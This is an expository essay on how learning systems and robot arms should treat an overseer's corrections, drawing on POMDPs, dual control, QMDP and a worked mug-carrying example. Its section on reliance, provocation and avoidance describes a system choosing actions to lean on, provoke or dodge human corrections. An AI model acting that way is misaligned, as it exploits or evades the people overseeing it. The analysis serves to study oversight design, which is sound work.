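# When an overseer's corrections both steer a system and teach it what is wanted

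## Corrections that act on a system and inform it

A robot arm carries a coffee mug from a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. The arm holds the mug higher above the table than the person likes, so the person pushes the arm down. The push moves the mug and is also a sign of what the person wants. An arm that can learn from it may carry the mug low for the rest of the trip without another push. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) built a theory of such pushes around this example in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. They noted that the usual robot controllers give way to the hand but return to the old path as soon as the person lets go, as though the push had been an accident.

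The same arrangement occurs whenever someone watches a system at work and can act on it. For example, a safety driver may take the wheel of a self-driving car, or an operator may stop a program halfway through a job. The *overseer* is the person or program that watches the system. An *intervention* is any act by the overseer that replaces, adds to or stops the system's own action. A *correction* is an intervention meant to bring the system's behaviour closer to what the overseer wants.

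Deciding how a learning system should treat corrections is harder than it looks, because a system that can learn from corrections can often predict them too. The system's own choices can then bring about the overseer's help.

### States, rewards and beliefs

The vocabulary for such problems comes from operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets it out for researchers in artificial intelligence. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, which for the arm means the positions and speeds of its joints. An *action* is what the system does next, here the torques its motors apply. A transition function T gives the probability of each next state after each action, and the *reward* R is a number that scores an action in a state. A *policy*, π, is a rule that assigns an action to every state. If the next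 state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

A good policy looks past the next reward. Its *value function* V gives the total reward that the policy can expect to collect from each state onwards:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of a state is the reward for the next action plus the average value of the state that action leads to, multiplied by a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The *Q-value* of an action is the value of taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Learning systems rarely have these quantities exactly, so they work with estimates.

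All this assumes that the system can see the state. When it cannot, it keeps a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look alike. The robot starts with a probability of one third on each of those three and tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If it then does not see the goal, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the first cell to 0.10 and raises the second and fourth to 0.45 each. If it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the fourth cell rises to 0.736.

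An *observation* is what the robot sees after each move. A decision problem in which the robot receives observations instead of seeing the full state is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot acts, the world changes, and the robot then receives an observation whose probability depends on the action and the new state. Seeing a bare cell changes only the robot's belief. But as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, a robot that drives forward may learn from the crash that it was in a dead end, so every action both changes the world and yields information. Control theorists study the consequences under the names of caution and probing.

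### One push, three roles

In the mug problem, the robot has access to its arm's position but not to what the person wants. Losey and colleagues write x for the arm's state, u_r for the robot's action and u_h for the human's push. In this notation, the push appears in three places.

It appears in the motion:

x′ = f(x, u_r + u_h)

The next state depends on the sum of the torques from the hand and the motors, so a torque from the hand has the same effect as an equal torque from the motors.

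It appears in the reward:

r = θ·φ(x, u_r, u_h) − λ‖u_h‖²

Here φ is a list of features of the task, each running from 0 to 1, such as how close the mug is to the table. The *preference parameter* θ is a matching list of weights, and the dot between them means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Someone who cares about the mug's height and little else has a large weight on closeness to the table and small weights elsewhere. The last term, the *effort cost*, grows with the square of the push, so pushing twice as hard makes it four times as large, and λ scales it. Losey and colleagues could have included effort among the features, but they say they kept it separate to stress that the robot should not rely on human guidance.

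Finally, the push is evidence. The person knows θ and the arm does not, so the arm holds a belief b(θ) and revises it by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) · b(θ)

The factor P models the person by giving the probability of each push from someone with preferences θ. If every push were equally likely whatever the person wanted, P would be the same for every θ and the belief would never change, as in a controller that treats pushes as accidents. Losey and colleagues instead assume that people choose, with some noise, pushes that have a high Q-value under their own θ, so P is proportional to e raised to that Q-value. A downward push is then much more likely from a person who wants the mug low, so observing one shifts the belief toward that preference.

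A push both moves the system and gives evidence of what the person wants, and it takes some care to keep these two roles apart. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) had already addressed the same problem in robot arms that a user steers with a joystick, for instance to pick up a bite of food. The user's input moves the arm and also reveals which bite the user is after. The method inferred the goal from the joystick input alone. If it had used the path that user and robot produced together, the system would have counted the arm's motion toward its best guess as further evidence for that guess, and would have grown more confident without learning anything new from the user.

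Losey and colleagues call their problem an "atypical" POMDP because the human's actions, which serve as the observations, also change the state and the reward. It is as if reading a sign on the wall also moved the robot along its row of cells.

Standard mathematics can handle corrections that both act on a system and inform it. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on training assistants, describes *assistance games*, in which two agents act in a shared environment with a shared reward function that the assistant does not fully know at the start. The paper cites a 2020 result that if the person's policy is fixed, finding the assistant's best reply to it is the same as solving an ordinary single-agent POMDP. The calculation averages over the pushes the person would make in each situation, which treats the person's hand as part of how the world reacts to the arm, much like friction.

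The trouble starts with this reduction, because a planner that solves the reduced problem counts the person's corrections among the effects of its own motions. Losey and colleagues write that solving their POMDP suggests that the robot should anticipate future human actions and choose its own with those in mind. A system that does this is an *anticipating planner*. If the person also plans, taking into account what the arm will learn, the problem becomes a two-player game known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Losey and colleagues name as the most general form of their problem.

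### How much a correction reveals

A push has a direction, and a press of the off switch has none. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that both can be evidence in the same way once one asks what else the person could have done. Someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing. The act therefore compares two courses of events: the robot's motion up to the switch followed by a standstill, and the motion the robot was about to complete. The probability of the switch is

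e^(β·r(stopped)) / (e^(β·r(stopped)) + e^(β·r(planned)))

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better course. Silence is informative by the same reasoning, since a person who could have stepped in and did not has also made a choice.

Real corrections are less reliable evidence than this. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports a small experiment in which eight people supervised a simulated robot in training on three tasks. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. A single correction can also mislead when it is one of several. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table. The person can push only one arm at a time, and pushing it away from the wet patch brings it closer to the other arm. A robot that interprets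 this push in isolation will conclude that the person wants the bag squeezed.

The timing of a correction can also be informative. The participants in *Q-OIL* tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled, and *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) starts from the idea that when and where a person steps in are cues to the person's goal. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested two sources of information separately on 876 corrections from 120 people. How people changed the robot's motion was the better guide to their goal, while the robot's behaviour just before an intervention did well at predicting corrections. Combining the two worked well for both purposes, even for people whose corrections were not used in training. Ordinary people's corrections are therefore regular enough for a planner to forecast them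 to a useful degree, without needing an idealised overseer.

### Two rounds with a mug

The following example uses round numbers to compare different ways of treating corrections. A robot arm carries a mug for the same person in each of two rounds. The person wants the same path both times, either high or low, and the arm initially assigns each a probability of one half. In each round the arm can take the high path, the low path or a middle path. It is given all the numbers below but never its score, and its only feedback is whether the person pushes it.

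The path the person wants is worth 10 and the opposite path is worth 0. The middle path is worth 7 whatever the person wants. The person gives up 4 to make a push. A push raises the opposite path only to 6, because part of the trip is already over when it comes. It would raise the middle path to 9.

| Path the arm takes | Worth without a push | Worth with a push | Worth with a push, less the effort cost | The person's response |
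|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one the person wants | 10 | no gain possible | no gain possible | silence |
| The opposite one | 0 | 6 | 2 | a push |
| The middle one | 7 | 9 | 5 | silence |

The person is short-sighted, meaning they consider only the current round and choose whichever action gives the better result in it. On the wrong path, pushing leaves 2 and staying silent leaves 0, so they push. On the middle path, pushing would leave 5 and staying silent leaves 7, so they stay silent, even though it is not the path they wanted. In the notation of Losey and colleagues, the worth of a path is θ·φ and the 4 deducted for a push is λ‖u_h‖².

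The person also never slips, which corresponds to a very large β in the formula of Jeon and colleagues. With β at 1, the same person would push on the wrong path about 88% of the time and on the middle path about 12%. Without slips, a single trip along the high path shows which path the person wants, the low one if they push and the high one if they stay silent. Both kinds of person are equally likely to stay silent on the middle path, so silence there leaves the belief at one half.

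The final score is the sum over both rounds, minus 4 for each push. A designer could leave this penalty out of the arm's own objective, and the planner would then choose actions as if pushes did not lower the score.

### Reliance, provocation and avoidance

Suppose the arm takes the high path in the first round. It may do so because a push will raise a wrong guess from 0 to 6. This is *reliance*, choosing an action because the system expects the overseer to repair the result. The arm may also take the high path because the person's response will show which path to take in the second round. This is *provocation*, choosing an action because it will draw a correction that carries information or reward. Javdani and colleagues describe how provocation would look with a joystick. A robot acting to gather information would move the user to wherever the user's inputs would differ most between goals.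 Earlier work suggests that people find it frustrating to serve as a machine's source of answers.

The arm may instead take the middle path every round because nobody pushes there. This would be *avoidance*, in which the system picks an action because it will draw no correction, whether or not the action serves the overseer. But a guaranteed 7 is a decent result for an arm that does not know what the person wants, so prudence could lead to the same path. Likewise, reliance and provocation both begin with the same move. Telling these motives apart requires changing the numbers, such as the penalty for a push or the number of rounds left, and seeing whether the choice changes.

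Researchers have taken four broad views of how a system should treat corrections. The first, which Losey and colleagues follow in practice, is that the system should learn from every correction but plan each move as if no more would come. The second comes from work on assistance games, which favours planning for the person's actions as both help and evidence, using a model of how the person will respond. Researchers are still developing this theory, as Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues do in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. A third group treats each intervention as a failure and tries to make interventions rarer. Some in this group also use the overseer's silence to learn which behaviour is good enough, as Spencer and colleagues do in a method that Wang and Fitzgerald summarise. The fourth view is that a system should learn as if interventions did not happen,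 so that they stop or redirect it in the moment without giving it any reason to seek or escape them.

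## What control theory says about acting while learning

Feldbaum introduced *dual control* in *Dual control theory. I* (1960) for machines that must steer a system before they know how it will respond. In *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), he described it as a combination of trial actions "of a cognitive nature" and directive actions that bring the system to the required state. Turning the wheel of an unfamiliar ship, for example, changes its course, and the speed of its response shows the helmsman how far to turn next time. An action has a *dual effect* when it changes both the system's state and the controller's later uncertainty.

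### Caution and the turn-off phenomenon

The simplest case has one number to steer and one unknown. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, use the system

x′ = a·x + b·u + ξ

The controller's target for the state x is zero, u is the input it applies, and ξ is random noise. The value of a is given, but the *gain* b, which sets how strongly the input moves the state, is unknown. The controller's probability distribution for b has mean μ and variance σ², and each input adds a penalty of U·u².

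*Certainty equivalence* means acting as if the current best estimate were the truth. The controller puts μ in place of b, and the input with the lowest cost at the next step is then

u = −aμx / (U + μ²)

If the controller instead averages the cost over all the values b might have, the variance appears in the denominator:

u = −aμx / (U + μ² + σ²)

The input should be smaller when the gain is more uncertain, because a strong input through a poorly known gain could throw the state far off target. This is *caution*, which means changing an action, usually to a smaller one, because uncertainty makes the original action risky.

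But small inputs also give the controller little information about b. After it observes the next state, the variance of its estimate of b falls to σ²Q / (u²σ² + Q), where Q is the variance of the noise. Suppose a = x = μ = Q = 1, σ² = 9 and U = 0. Certainty equivalence applies an input of −1 and cuts the variance from 9 to 0.9. The cautious controller applies −0.1 and still has a variance of about 8.3, so its next input is likely to be small too. In the extreme case, which engineers call the *turn-off phenomenon*, the controller neither acts nor learns, even when the state is far from zero. DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a set of course slides, recommends cautious control only for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly constant. When the gain drifts, it keeps adding uncertainty that small inputs do not remove.

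Klenske and Hennig point out that the cautious formula is exactly right when only one step remains. It goes wrong when more steps remain, because it leaves out the value of what the controller could learn in time to use.

### Anticipating future measurements

Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, distinguished two terms that engineers had used interchangeably. A *feedback* controller uses every measurement it has received. A *closed-loop* controller also takes into account that it will receive more. The values of those future measurements are unknown, but the controller has information about what it will measure and how noisy the sensor is, so it can calculate how much each possible action would reduce its later uncertainty.

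Certainty equivalence and the cautious formula both give feedback controllers. These controllers may learn a good deal, but Tse calls this learning "accidental" because they would have chosen the same inputs if no further measurements were coming. Only a closed-loop controller can use *probing*, which means acting partly to learn something useful later. An anticipating planner is a closed-loop controller whose future measurements include a person's corrections.

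Tse compared the approaches on a simulated system with six unknown parameters. Over twenty runs, the average cost was 114 for certainty equivalence, 14 for an approximate dual controller, and 6 for a controller that knew the true parameters. The dual controller used more than twice as much control energy as certainty equivalence before the final stage, which gave it better estimates for that stage.

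Tse then made the task harder by requiring an exact final state instead of one coordinate of it. The dual controller's average cost rose to 28, but the certainty-equivalence controller's fell to 104. The harder task required the certainty-equivalence controller to apply larger inputs before the end, and these happened to reveal more about the system. A controller that never plans to learn can therefore do better on a harder task.

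### Splitting the expected cost

In principle, the controller can solve Feldbaum's problem exactly by working backwards from the last step and choosing, for every possible belief, the action with the lowest expected total cost. This is rarely feasible. Klenske and Hennig show that even with one state, one unknown gain and two steps, the required averages have no closed formula.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, therefore used an approximation. For each input the controller might apply now, it predicts the next state and plots the path that would follow if there were no noise and its estimates were correct. It then adds the cost of small deviations from that path. The expected cost splits into three parts:

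J = J_D + J_C + J_P

The deterministic part, J_D, is the cost along the predicted path. The caution and probing parts are

J_C = ½ tr[K(k+1)·P(k+1|k)] + ½ Σ tr[K(j+1)·Q(j)]

J_P = ½ Σ tr[H(j)·P(j|j)]

The present time is k, and the sums run over the later times j at which the controller will act. P(k+1|k) is the uncertainty about the next state before the controller measures it, Q(j) is the variance of later disturbances, and P(j|j) is the uncertainty that will remain after the measurement at time j. K and H are weights that turn uncertainty into cost, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

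The caution part covers the controller's current uncertainty and the random disturbances still to come. The controller can't remove either, but its action affects how much they harm performance. The probing part covers the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes later decisions, which it can reduce by choosing an informative action now. H therefore gives an approximate value for future information. The controller picks the input that minimizes the sum of all three parts.

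### Two steps with an unknown gain

Bar-Shalom and Tse tried this on a system that lasts only two steps:

x(k+1) = 0.7·x(k) + b·u(k) + 3.5 + v(k)

The state starts at zero, and the constant 3.5 pushes it upwards at each step. The noise v has a variance of 0.2. The controller measures the state exactly, but the gain b is fixed and unknown. The cost is half the sum of x(1)², x(2)², r·u(0)² and r·u(1)², so the controller should hold the state near zero without large inputs.

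In Case I, the belief about b has mean −0.5 and variance 0.5, and r is 1. The certainty-equivalence controller applies a first input of 2.53. A larger input raises the caution part, because it passes through an uncertain gain, and lowers the probing part, because it reveals more about that gain. The caution part changes faster, so the dual controller applies a smaller input, 1.33. Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated 10,000 runs for each first input they tried and found that the true optimum was 1.63.

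In Case IV, the belief about b has mean zero and r is 0.2. The best estimate is that inputs have no effect, so certainty equivalence applies no input. The first state then contains no information about b, because b was multiplied by an input of zero. The estimate therefore stays at zero, and so does the second input.

| | Certainty equivalence | Cautious | Dual | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case I, first input | 2.53 | 1.71 | 1.33 | 1.63 |
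| Case I, average cost | 18.16 | 17.24 | 17.35 | 17.23 |
| Case IV, first input | 0 | 0 | 2.40 | 1.67 |
| Case IV, average cost | 24.10 | 24.10 | 18.70 | 17.60 |

The cautious controller also applies no input in Case IV, as do two other adaptive methods in the comparison. The dual controller applies 2.40 and achieves more than four fifths of the possible reduction in cost. An input of −2.40 would work equally well, since the gain is as likely to be positive as negative, and either input moves the system in a direction that gives evidence of the gain's sign. The optimal input of 1.67 raises the expected cost of the first step by about 1 and lowers that of the second by about 7.5.

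Case I gives less support for anticipating future measurements. The dual controller beat certainty equivalence, but the cautious controller, which ignores those measurements, came closer to the optimum. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute this to the short horizon and accidental learning. An input of 1.71, chosen only to steer, already provides much of the available information about b.

Bar-Shalom and Tse's approximation can also fail when probing would help. In Case VII, the cost excludes the first state, so early experiments add little to it. The optimal first input is 0.85 and certainty equivalence gives 0.34, but the dual controller applied 0.08 and had the highest average cost of the five methods. Bar-Shalom and Tse concluded that no method was best overall. Anticipating future learning helped most in Case IV, where a controller that only steers learns nothing.

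### When anticipation adds nothing

Probing is never worthwhile in linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems, where the system is linear, the objective is quadratic, and the sensor measures a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise of fixed size. As Tse explains, the uncertainty left after each measurement does not depend on the inputs. The controller can therefore calculate that uncertainty before it starts, and certainty equivalence is optimal.

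Letting sensor noise depend on the state is enough to give actions a dual effect, just as walking closer to a sign makes it easier to read. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, gives an example in which the controller can stay at position 0 or move to position 2, and is equally unsure of the resulting state either way. If the sensor is equally noisy everywhere, both actions yield the same amount of information. If the noise variance at position x is 1 + x², it is 1 at position 0 and 5 at position 2, so staying yields about three times as much information as moving.

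In 1974 Bar-Shalom and Tse published a theorem that appeared to settle when certainty equivalence is optimal. It covers linear systems with a quadratic cost and any kind of sensor, provided the sensor noise is independent of the disturbances to the system. According to the theorem, certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of cost weights if and only if past inputs do not affect the covariance of the estimation error, a matrix that describes how far off the controller's estimates are likely to be.

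Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in one direction of Bar-Shalom and Tse's proof. The absence of a dual effect makes certainty equivalence optimal, but the reverse does not hold. The proof divides the expected cost into a part that the certainty-equivalent input minimises and a remainder that contains the future uncertainty. Changing the penalty on inputs moves the certainty-equivalent input but not the minimum of the remainder. Bar-Shalom and Tse inferred that the two could coincide for every penalty only if the remainder did not depend on the input. They overlooked the case in which the estimated state is zero. The certainty-equivalent input is then zero for any penalty, and the remainder can have its minimum there too.

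Derpich and Yüksel's counterexample uses a sensor that reports nothing at odd times and only the sign of the state at even times. At time 1 the controller's only information is that the state has a bell-shaped distribution around zero, so certainty equivalence gives an input of zero. Any other input would shift the next state's distribution to one side, making that state's sign easier to predict and therefore less informative. The input has a dual effect, but zero is the best choice for both steering and learning.

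The 1974 condition is also stricter than it needs to be, because it must hold for every possible input. Derpich and Yüksel require only that the average squared error be the same across a set of policies that includes the optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. For example, a sensor may be exact within a certain range and noisy outside it. If good control never takes the state out of that range, the controller can ignore the dual effect of inputs that would.

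Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, restate the condition in terms of cost. In their model the controller applies an input u and observes y = θu + e, where θ is unknown and e is noise. Any input except zero reduces the variance P of its belief about θ, so the 1974 condition always fails. They ask instead whether the expected future cost depends on the input. Write that cost as J(m, P), where m is the controller's estimate of θ. A measurement that lowers the variance by η also moves the estimate by a random amount whose variance is η. The two effects on cost always cancel if J satisfies the heat equation:

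∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m²

Suppose the expected future cost is J = m² + λP, where m is the controller's estimate and P is the variance of its error. A measurement that reduces P by η then changes the expected future cost by (1 − λ)η. If λ is above 1, learning lowers the cost, so the controller has a reason to probe. If λ is exactly 1, every input still changes what the controller will know, but that knowledge doesn't affect the expected cost, and certainty equivalence is optimal. This result covers one step of planning with a given future cost, not a whole multi-step problem. It implies that a dual effect is a reason to probe only if what the controller learns also lowers its later costs.

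### Losses that grow with time

A small loss at each step can add up over a long run. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) considers sensors whose readings depend on the input multiplied by the state, so a zero input returns only noise. The optimal input is then not a linear function of the estimated state. In *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026), Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues calculated how much certainty equivalence loses in a one-dimensional version of the problem.

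A certainty-equivalent controller responds to a small estimate with a small input, which produces a weak measurement. When the estimate is small, its square changes at each step by an average factor of about D² + q, where D is the factor by which the controller would shrink a state it knew exactly and q measures how much information its inputs produce. If D² + q is below 1, the estimate and the inputs both fade towards zero. The controller's total gain over one that never uses its sensor is then no more than a fixed amount, however long the run.

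Maynard-Zhang and colleagues show that occasional probes can rescue such a controller. Their policy adds a fixed nudge to the input when the estimate is small, the uncertainty is high and it has not probed recently. If q is larger than

(1 − A²)(1 − D²) / (2(1 − AD))

where A is the factor by which the state would shrink without control, the advantage of this policy over the controller that ignores its sensor grows in proportion to the length of the run. With A at 0.9 and D at 0.5, this happens for q above about 0.13, while the gains from certainty equivalence stay bounded until q reaches at least 0.75. If the sensor is very noisy, q is so small that no policy gains more than a fixed amount, and probing is not worth its cost.

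### When the measurement is a push

Turn-off can also occur in the mug example. With one round left, the middle path is worth 7, and the high path is worth 10 or 2, an average of 6. A cautious arm therefore takes the middle path, learns nothing, and has the same reason to take it next time. Over ten rounds it would collect 70, whereas one informative trip followed by nine along the correct path would collect 96 on average.

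Accidental learning also happens with an overseer's corrections. If a robot arm follows its best guess without planning for corrections, the overseer will still push it when the guess is bad enough. The QMDP approximation, which plans as though all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, depends on this kind of learning.

But in Bar-Shalom and Tse's equations, a sensor reading informs the controller without changing the system. A push also moves the arm, so the reading is one of the disturbances to the system. This violates the 1974 theorem's independence assumption, and it changes how much the arm loses by probing. Suppose the person could only call out, without effort, that the path was wrong. The high path would then be worth 10 or 0, an average of 5. Compared with the middle path, trying it would lose 2 now and gain 3 in the next round. A push repairs part of the mistake, which reduces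 the immediate loss to 1 even after subtracting the person's effort. If the designer leaves that effort out of the arm's objective, the high path averages 8, and the arm chooses it over the middle path even in the last round, when information is no longer useful.

The two systems also differ in what is unknown. Bar-Shalom and Tse's controller has a known cost function and can measure how far the state is from zero, so it can test the gain without anyone's help. The arm can learn what counts as a good result only from the person's response, so each experiment takes up some of the person's attention. This also applies to planners that deliberately probe people.

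Finally, a person has aims and may react to the way the arm behaves, whereas a gain stays the same whether or not a controller is testing it, and an engineer can measure a sensor's noise in advance. Someone who notices that the arm is making mistakes on purpose to see how they respond might push harder than usual to discourage this, or might stop pushing altogether. The arm would then have made its forecasts wrong by acting on them, and it could treat the lack of pushes as approval when the person has given up.

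## Learning from corrections without planning on them

If a robot knew exactly what a person wanted, the person would never need to push it. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) therefore concluded that, when planning, the robot "should not rely on the human to move the ..." and should consider the push "only for its information value", even though a push also moves the arm.

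The rule suits jobs that a robot should be able to do alone, such as carrying a mug. *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) contrasts these with jobs such as sawing or assembling a table, where a person and a robot have to act together throughout. When a robot carries a mug, each push from the person takes effort and suggests that the robot's plan was wrong.

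### The QMDP approximation

Losey and colleagues put the rule into practice with an approximation called QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (1995). For each possible θ, the robot calculates the Q-value of an action as though it knew that θ was the right one. It then averages these values over its belief:

Q(x, u_r, b) = ∫ b(θ) Q(x, u_r, θ) dθ

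The robot takes the action with the highest average. After the person's next push, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule and calculates again.

Each Q-value inside the integral is calculated as if the robot will act optimally for that θ from the next step onwards. Averaging them therefore amounts to assuming that the robot will learn θ at the next step, whatever it does now, so its uncertainty about θ affects only its present action.

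QMDP therefore differs from certainty equivalence, which commits to the single best estimate. In an experiment by Javdani and colleagues, a QMDP robot helped users pick up a bite of food with a fork. Before it could tell which bite a user wanted, it turned the fork to a suitable angle and moved it towards all the bites. Another method waited until it was confident of one bite. This took 29.4 seconds on average, and the method assisted only 31% of the time. Users finished faster and moved the joystick less with the QMDP robot.

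QMDP also gives the robot no reason to probe, because it plans as if the robot is about to learn θ anyway. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) discusses a class of useful information-gathering actions that such planners never take. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) concludes that QMDP policies are inherently suboptimal, because the best policy has to weigh new information against immediate reward.

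Losey and colleagues also credit QMDP with keeping the robot from relying on the person, but that takes a further assumption. QMDP plans as if θ will soon be known, which removes probing but leaves the person in the problem. A standard QMDP planner would still predict the person's pushes and count their effect on the arm. Javdani and colleagues describe this standard version and then use a simpler one, which assumes the user stops giving input and the robot completes the task alone. The robot of Losey and colleagues likewise plans as if it were working in isolation, and this assumption removes its reliance on the person.

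### Two trips along the middle path

In the mug example, a QMDP arm that plans alone values the middle path at 17, which is 7 for this round plus 10 for a second round in which it will know what the person wants. It values the high path at 15, which is an average of 5 for this round, since the path is worth either 10 or 0, plus the same 10 for the second round. The low path is also worth 15.

The arm takes the middle path, nobody pushes it, and its belief stays at one half. In the last round the middle path is worth 7 and the others average 5, so the arm takes the middle path again. It learns nothing and earns 14 in total.

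The calculation gave 17 because it included a perfect second round that the arm could not bring about. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that QMDP gives an upper bound on the value any policy can achieve. A planner that accounted for what it would learn from a push would choose the high or low path first and average 16. More rounds don't help the QMDP arm. With ten rounds to go, it values the middle path at 97 and the high path at 95, and it chooses the middle path in every round.

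The same numbers show what each assumption does:

| How the QMDP arm plans | Value of the middle path | Value of the high or low path |
|---|---|---|
| As if nobody will push | 17 | 15 |
| Predicting pushes and counting the person's effort | 17 | 16 |
| Predicting pushes and ignoring the person's effort | 17 | 18 |

In the last row, the arm chooses the high or low path. Information has no value in a QMDP calculation, so the arm is relying on the person's corrections rather than seeking information. Planning as if no corrections will come rules out this reliance, even if the designer has forgotten to include a penalty for the person's effort.

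### The case for planning alone

The arm loses 2 points in this example because the person doesn't push on the middle path. Suppose a push took 1 point from the person instead of 4. Pushing on the middle path would then leave 8, which is better than 7, so the person would push, and the direction would show which path they wanted. The arm would earn 8 and then 10, a total of 18, compared with an average of 17.5 from starting on the high or low path, so the arm that ignored future pushes would have made the best choice.

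Ignoring future pushes therefore does little harm when people readily correct small errors. Javdani and colleagues defend QMDP on the grounds that someone steering with a joystick gives input all the time, so the robot gains information without seeking it. They cite work in other domains where information also arrives unsought, and where QMDP did about as well as methods that plan to gather it. The argument is weaker for an overseer who watches a mostly independent robot and steps in only when something goes badly wrong.

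Planning without counting on corrections also protects against mistakes about the person. Javdani and colleagues point out that their simpler version is more robust to errors in the user model because it doesn't have to predict what the user will do next. Suppose the person with the mug has left the room. An arm that takes the high path and treats the silence as approval will take it again and earn 20 or 0, an average of 10. The arm on the middle path still earns 14. If the person watches both rounds with probability p and neither round otherwise, the first arm averages 10 + 6p, which is more than 14 only if p is greater than two thirds.

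Planning on corrections is also hard to do in time, because the arm has to respond while the person's hand is still on it. For an arm with seven joints and three features, a full planner would have to work with a 17-dimensional state, with a position and a speed for each joint and a weight for each feature. Losey and colleagues reported that the POMDP solvers of the time could not solve even a toy problem exactly within a second.

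### From a push to a new path

Even QMDP is too slow for a real robot arm, so Losey and colleagues simplified it further. Their robot keeps a single best estimate, θ̂, instead of a full belief, and plans whole paths rather than separate actions.

A path ξ is a series of arm states from start to goal, and Φ(ξ) adds up each feature along it. The robot plans the path ξ_r with the highest θ̂·Φ(ξ). Its motors then hold the arm to this path as a spring and damper would, so the person can push the arm aside but feels some resistance.

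A push happens at one moment, but the person probably wants more than one point on the path to change. The robot therefore bends the path around the push:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

U_h contains the push at the present moment and zeros at all other times, and μ sets how far the path bends. The matrix A links each point to its neighbours, so the push shifts a smooth stretch of the path instead of making a single point jump, and the two ends stay in place.

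The robot treats the bent path ξ_h as the one the person would prefer. The probability of this path for a given θ is approximately

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ≈ e^(θ·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

A bent path is thus more likely if it scores better under θ, and less likely if reaching it takes a lot of effort. Losey and colleagues combine this with a bell-shaped prior of variance α around the starting weights θ̂⁰. The most probable θ is then the one that maximises

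Σ θ·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ̂⁰‖² / 2α

where the sum runs over the time steps so far. The effort term has dropped out because it does not depend on θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update after each push:

θ̂′ = θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

Suppose closeness to the table totals 3 along the planned path and 5 along the bent one, and α is 0.1. The weight on closeness then rises by 0.2. The robot plans a new path with the updated weights, and the cycle repeats. Because the weights apply everywhere, a push towards one table also brings the arm closer to a second table later in the trip.

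Losey and colleagues replan from the start of the path each time, although the part the arm has already covered no longer matters. If each new path began at the arm's current position, the person would feel no resistance and could not tell by touch whether the plan still needed correcting.

Without a push, ξ_h and ξ_r are the same path, so the update leaves the weights unchanged. In the mug example, an arm using this rule would not become more confident after an unopposed trip along the high path.

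Using a single estimate can still do better than full QMDP. If the arm's first estimate leans even slightly towards the high path, the arm takes that path instead of the middle one, and the person pushes it if the guess is wrong. Provided one push is enough to change the estimate, this accidental learning gives the arm an average of 16 over the two rounds.

Losey and O'Malley note that this method is practical only for simple tasks with a few features, because replanning a complex path takes more than a second. Their alternative directly adjusts the numbers that describe the path, which takes less than a millisecond. It works well with noisy corrections, but methods that do not learn eventually perform better when the designer has badly misjudged which numbers should describe the path.

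### Unintended learning

Someone who pushes a cup down towards the table may tilt it at the same time. The update then changes the weight on the cup's angle as well as its height, and the person has to push again to correct the weight on angle. Losey and colleagues call this *unintended learning*.

They reduce it by assuming that each push is about one feature. If the person wanted to raise a feature's weight, the ideal push would change the path just as raising that weight would. Calculating that change takes too long during a push, so the robot assumes that raising a weight mainly changes that weight's feature. It then finds the feature that changed most between the planned and bent paths and updates only that feature's weight, though the next push can update a different one.

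Losey and colleagues simulated both rules with a person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their body. This person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps with the original rule, which updates all weights at once, and 3.56 with the one-feature rule. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two rules produced the same behaviour.

### What the simulations compared

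In another simulation, Losey and colleagues compared the fast method with what they call a complete solution, and with a robot that did not learn and returned to its original path after every push. They measured *regret*, which is how much worse the robot's path is than the one the person wants. When the simulated person pushed as the robot's model assumed, the normalised regret was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for the complete solution. They called this difference negligible compared with the gap between either method and the robot that did not learn.

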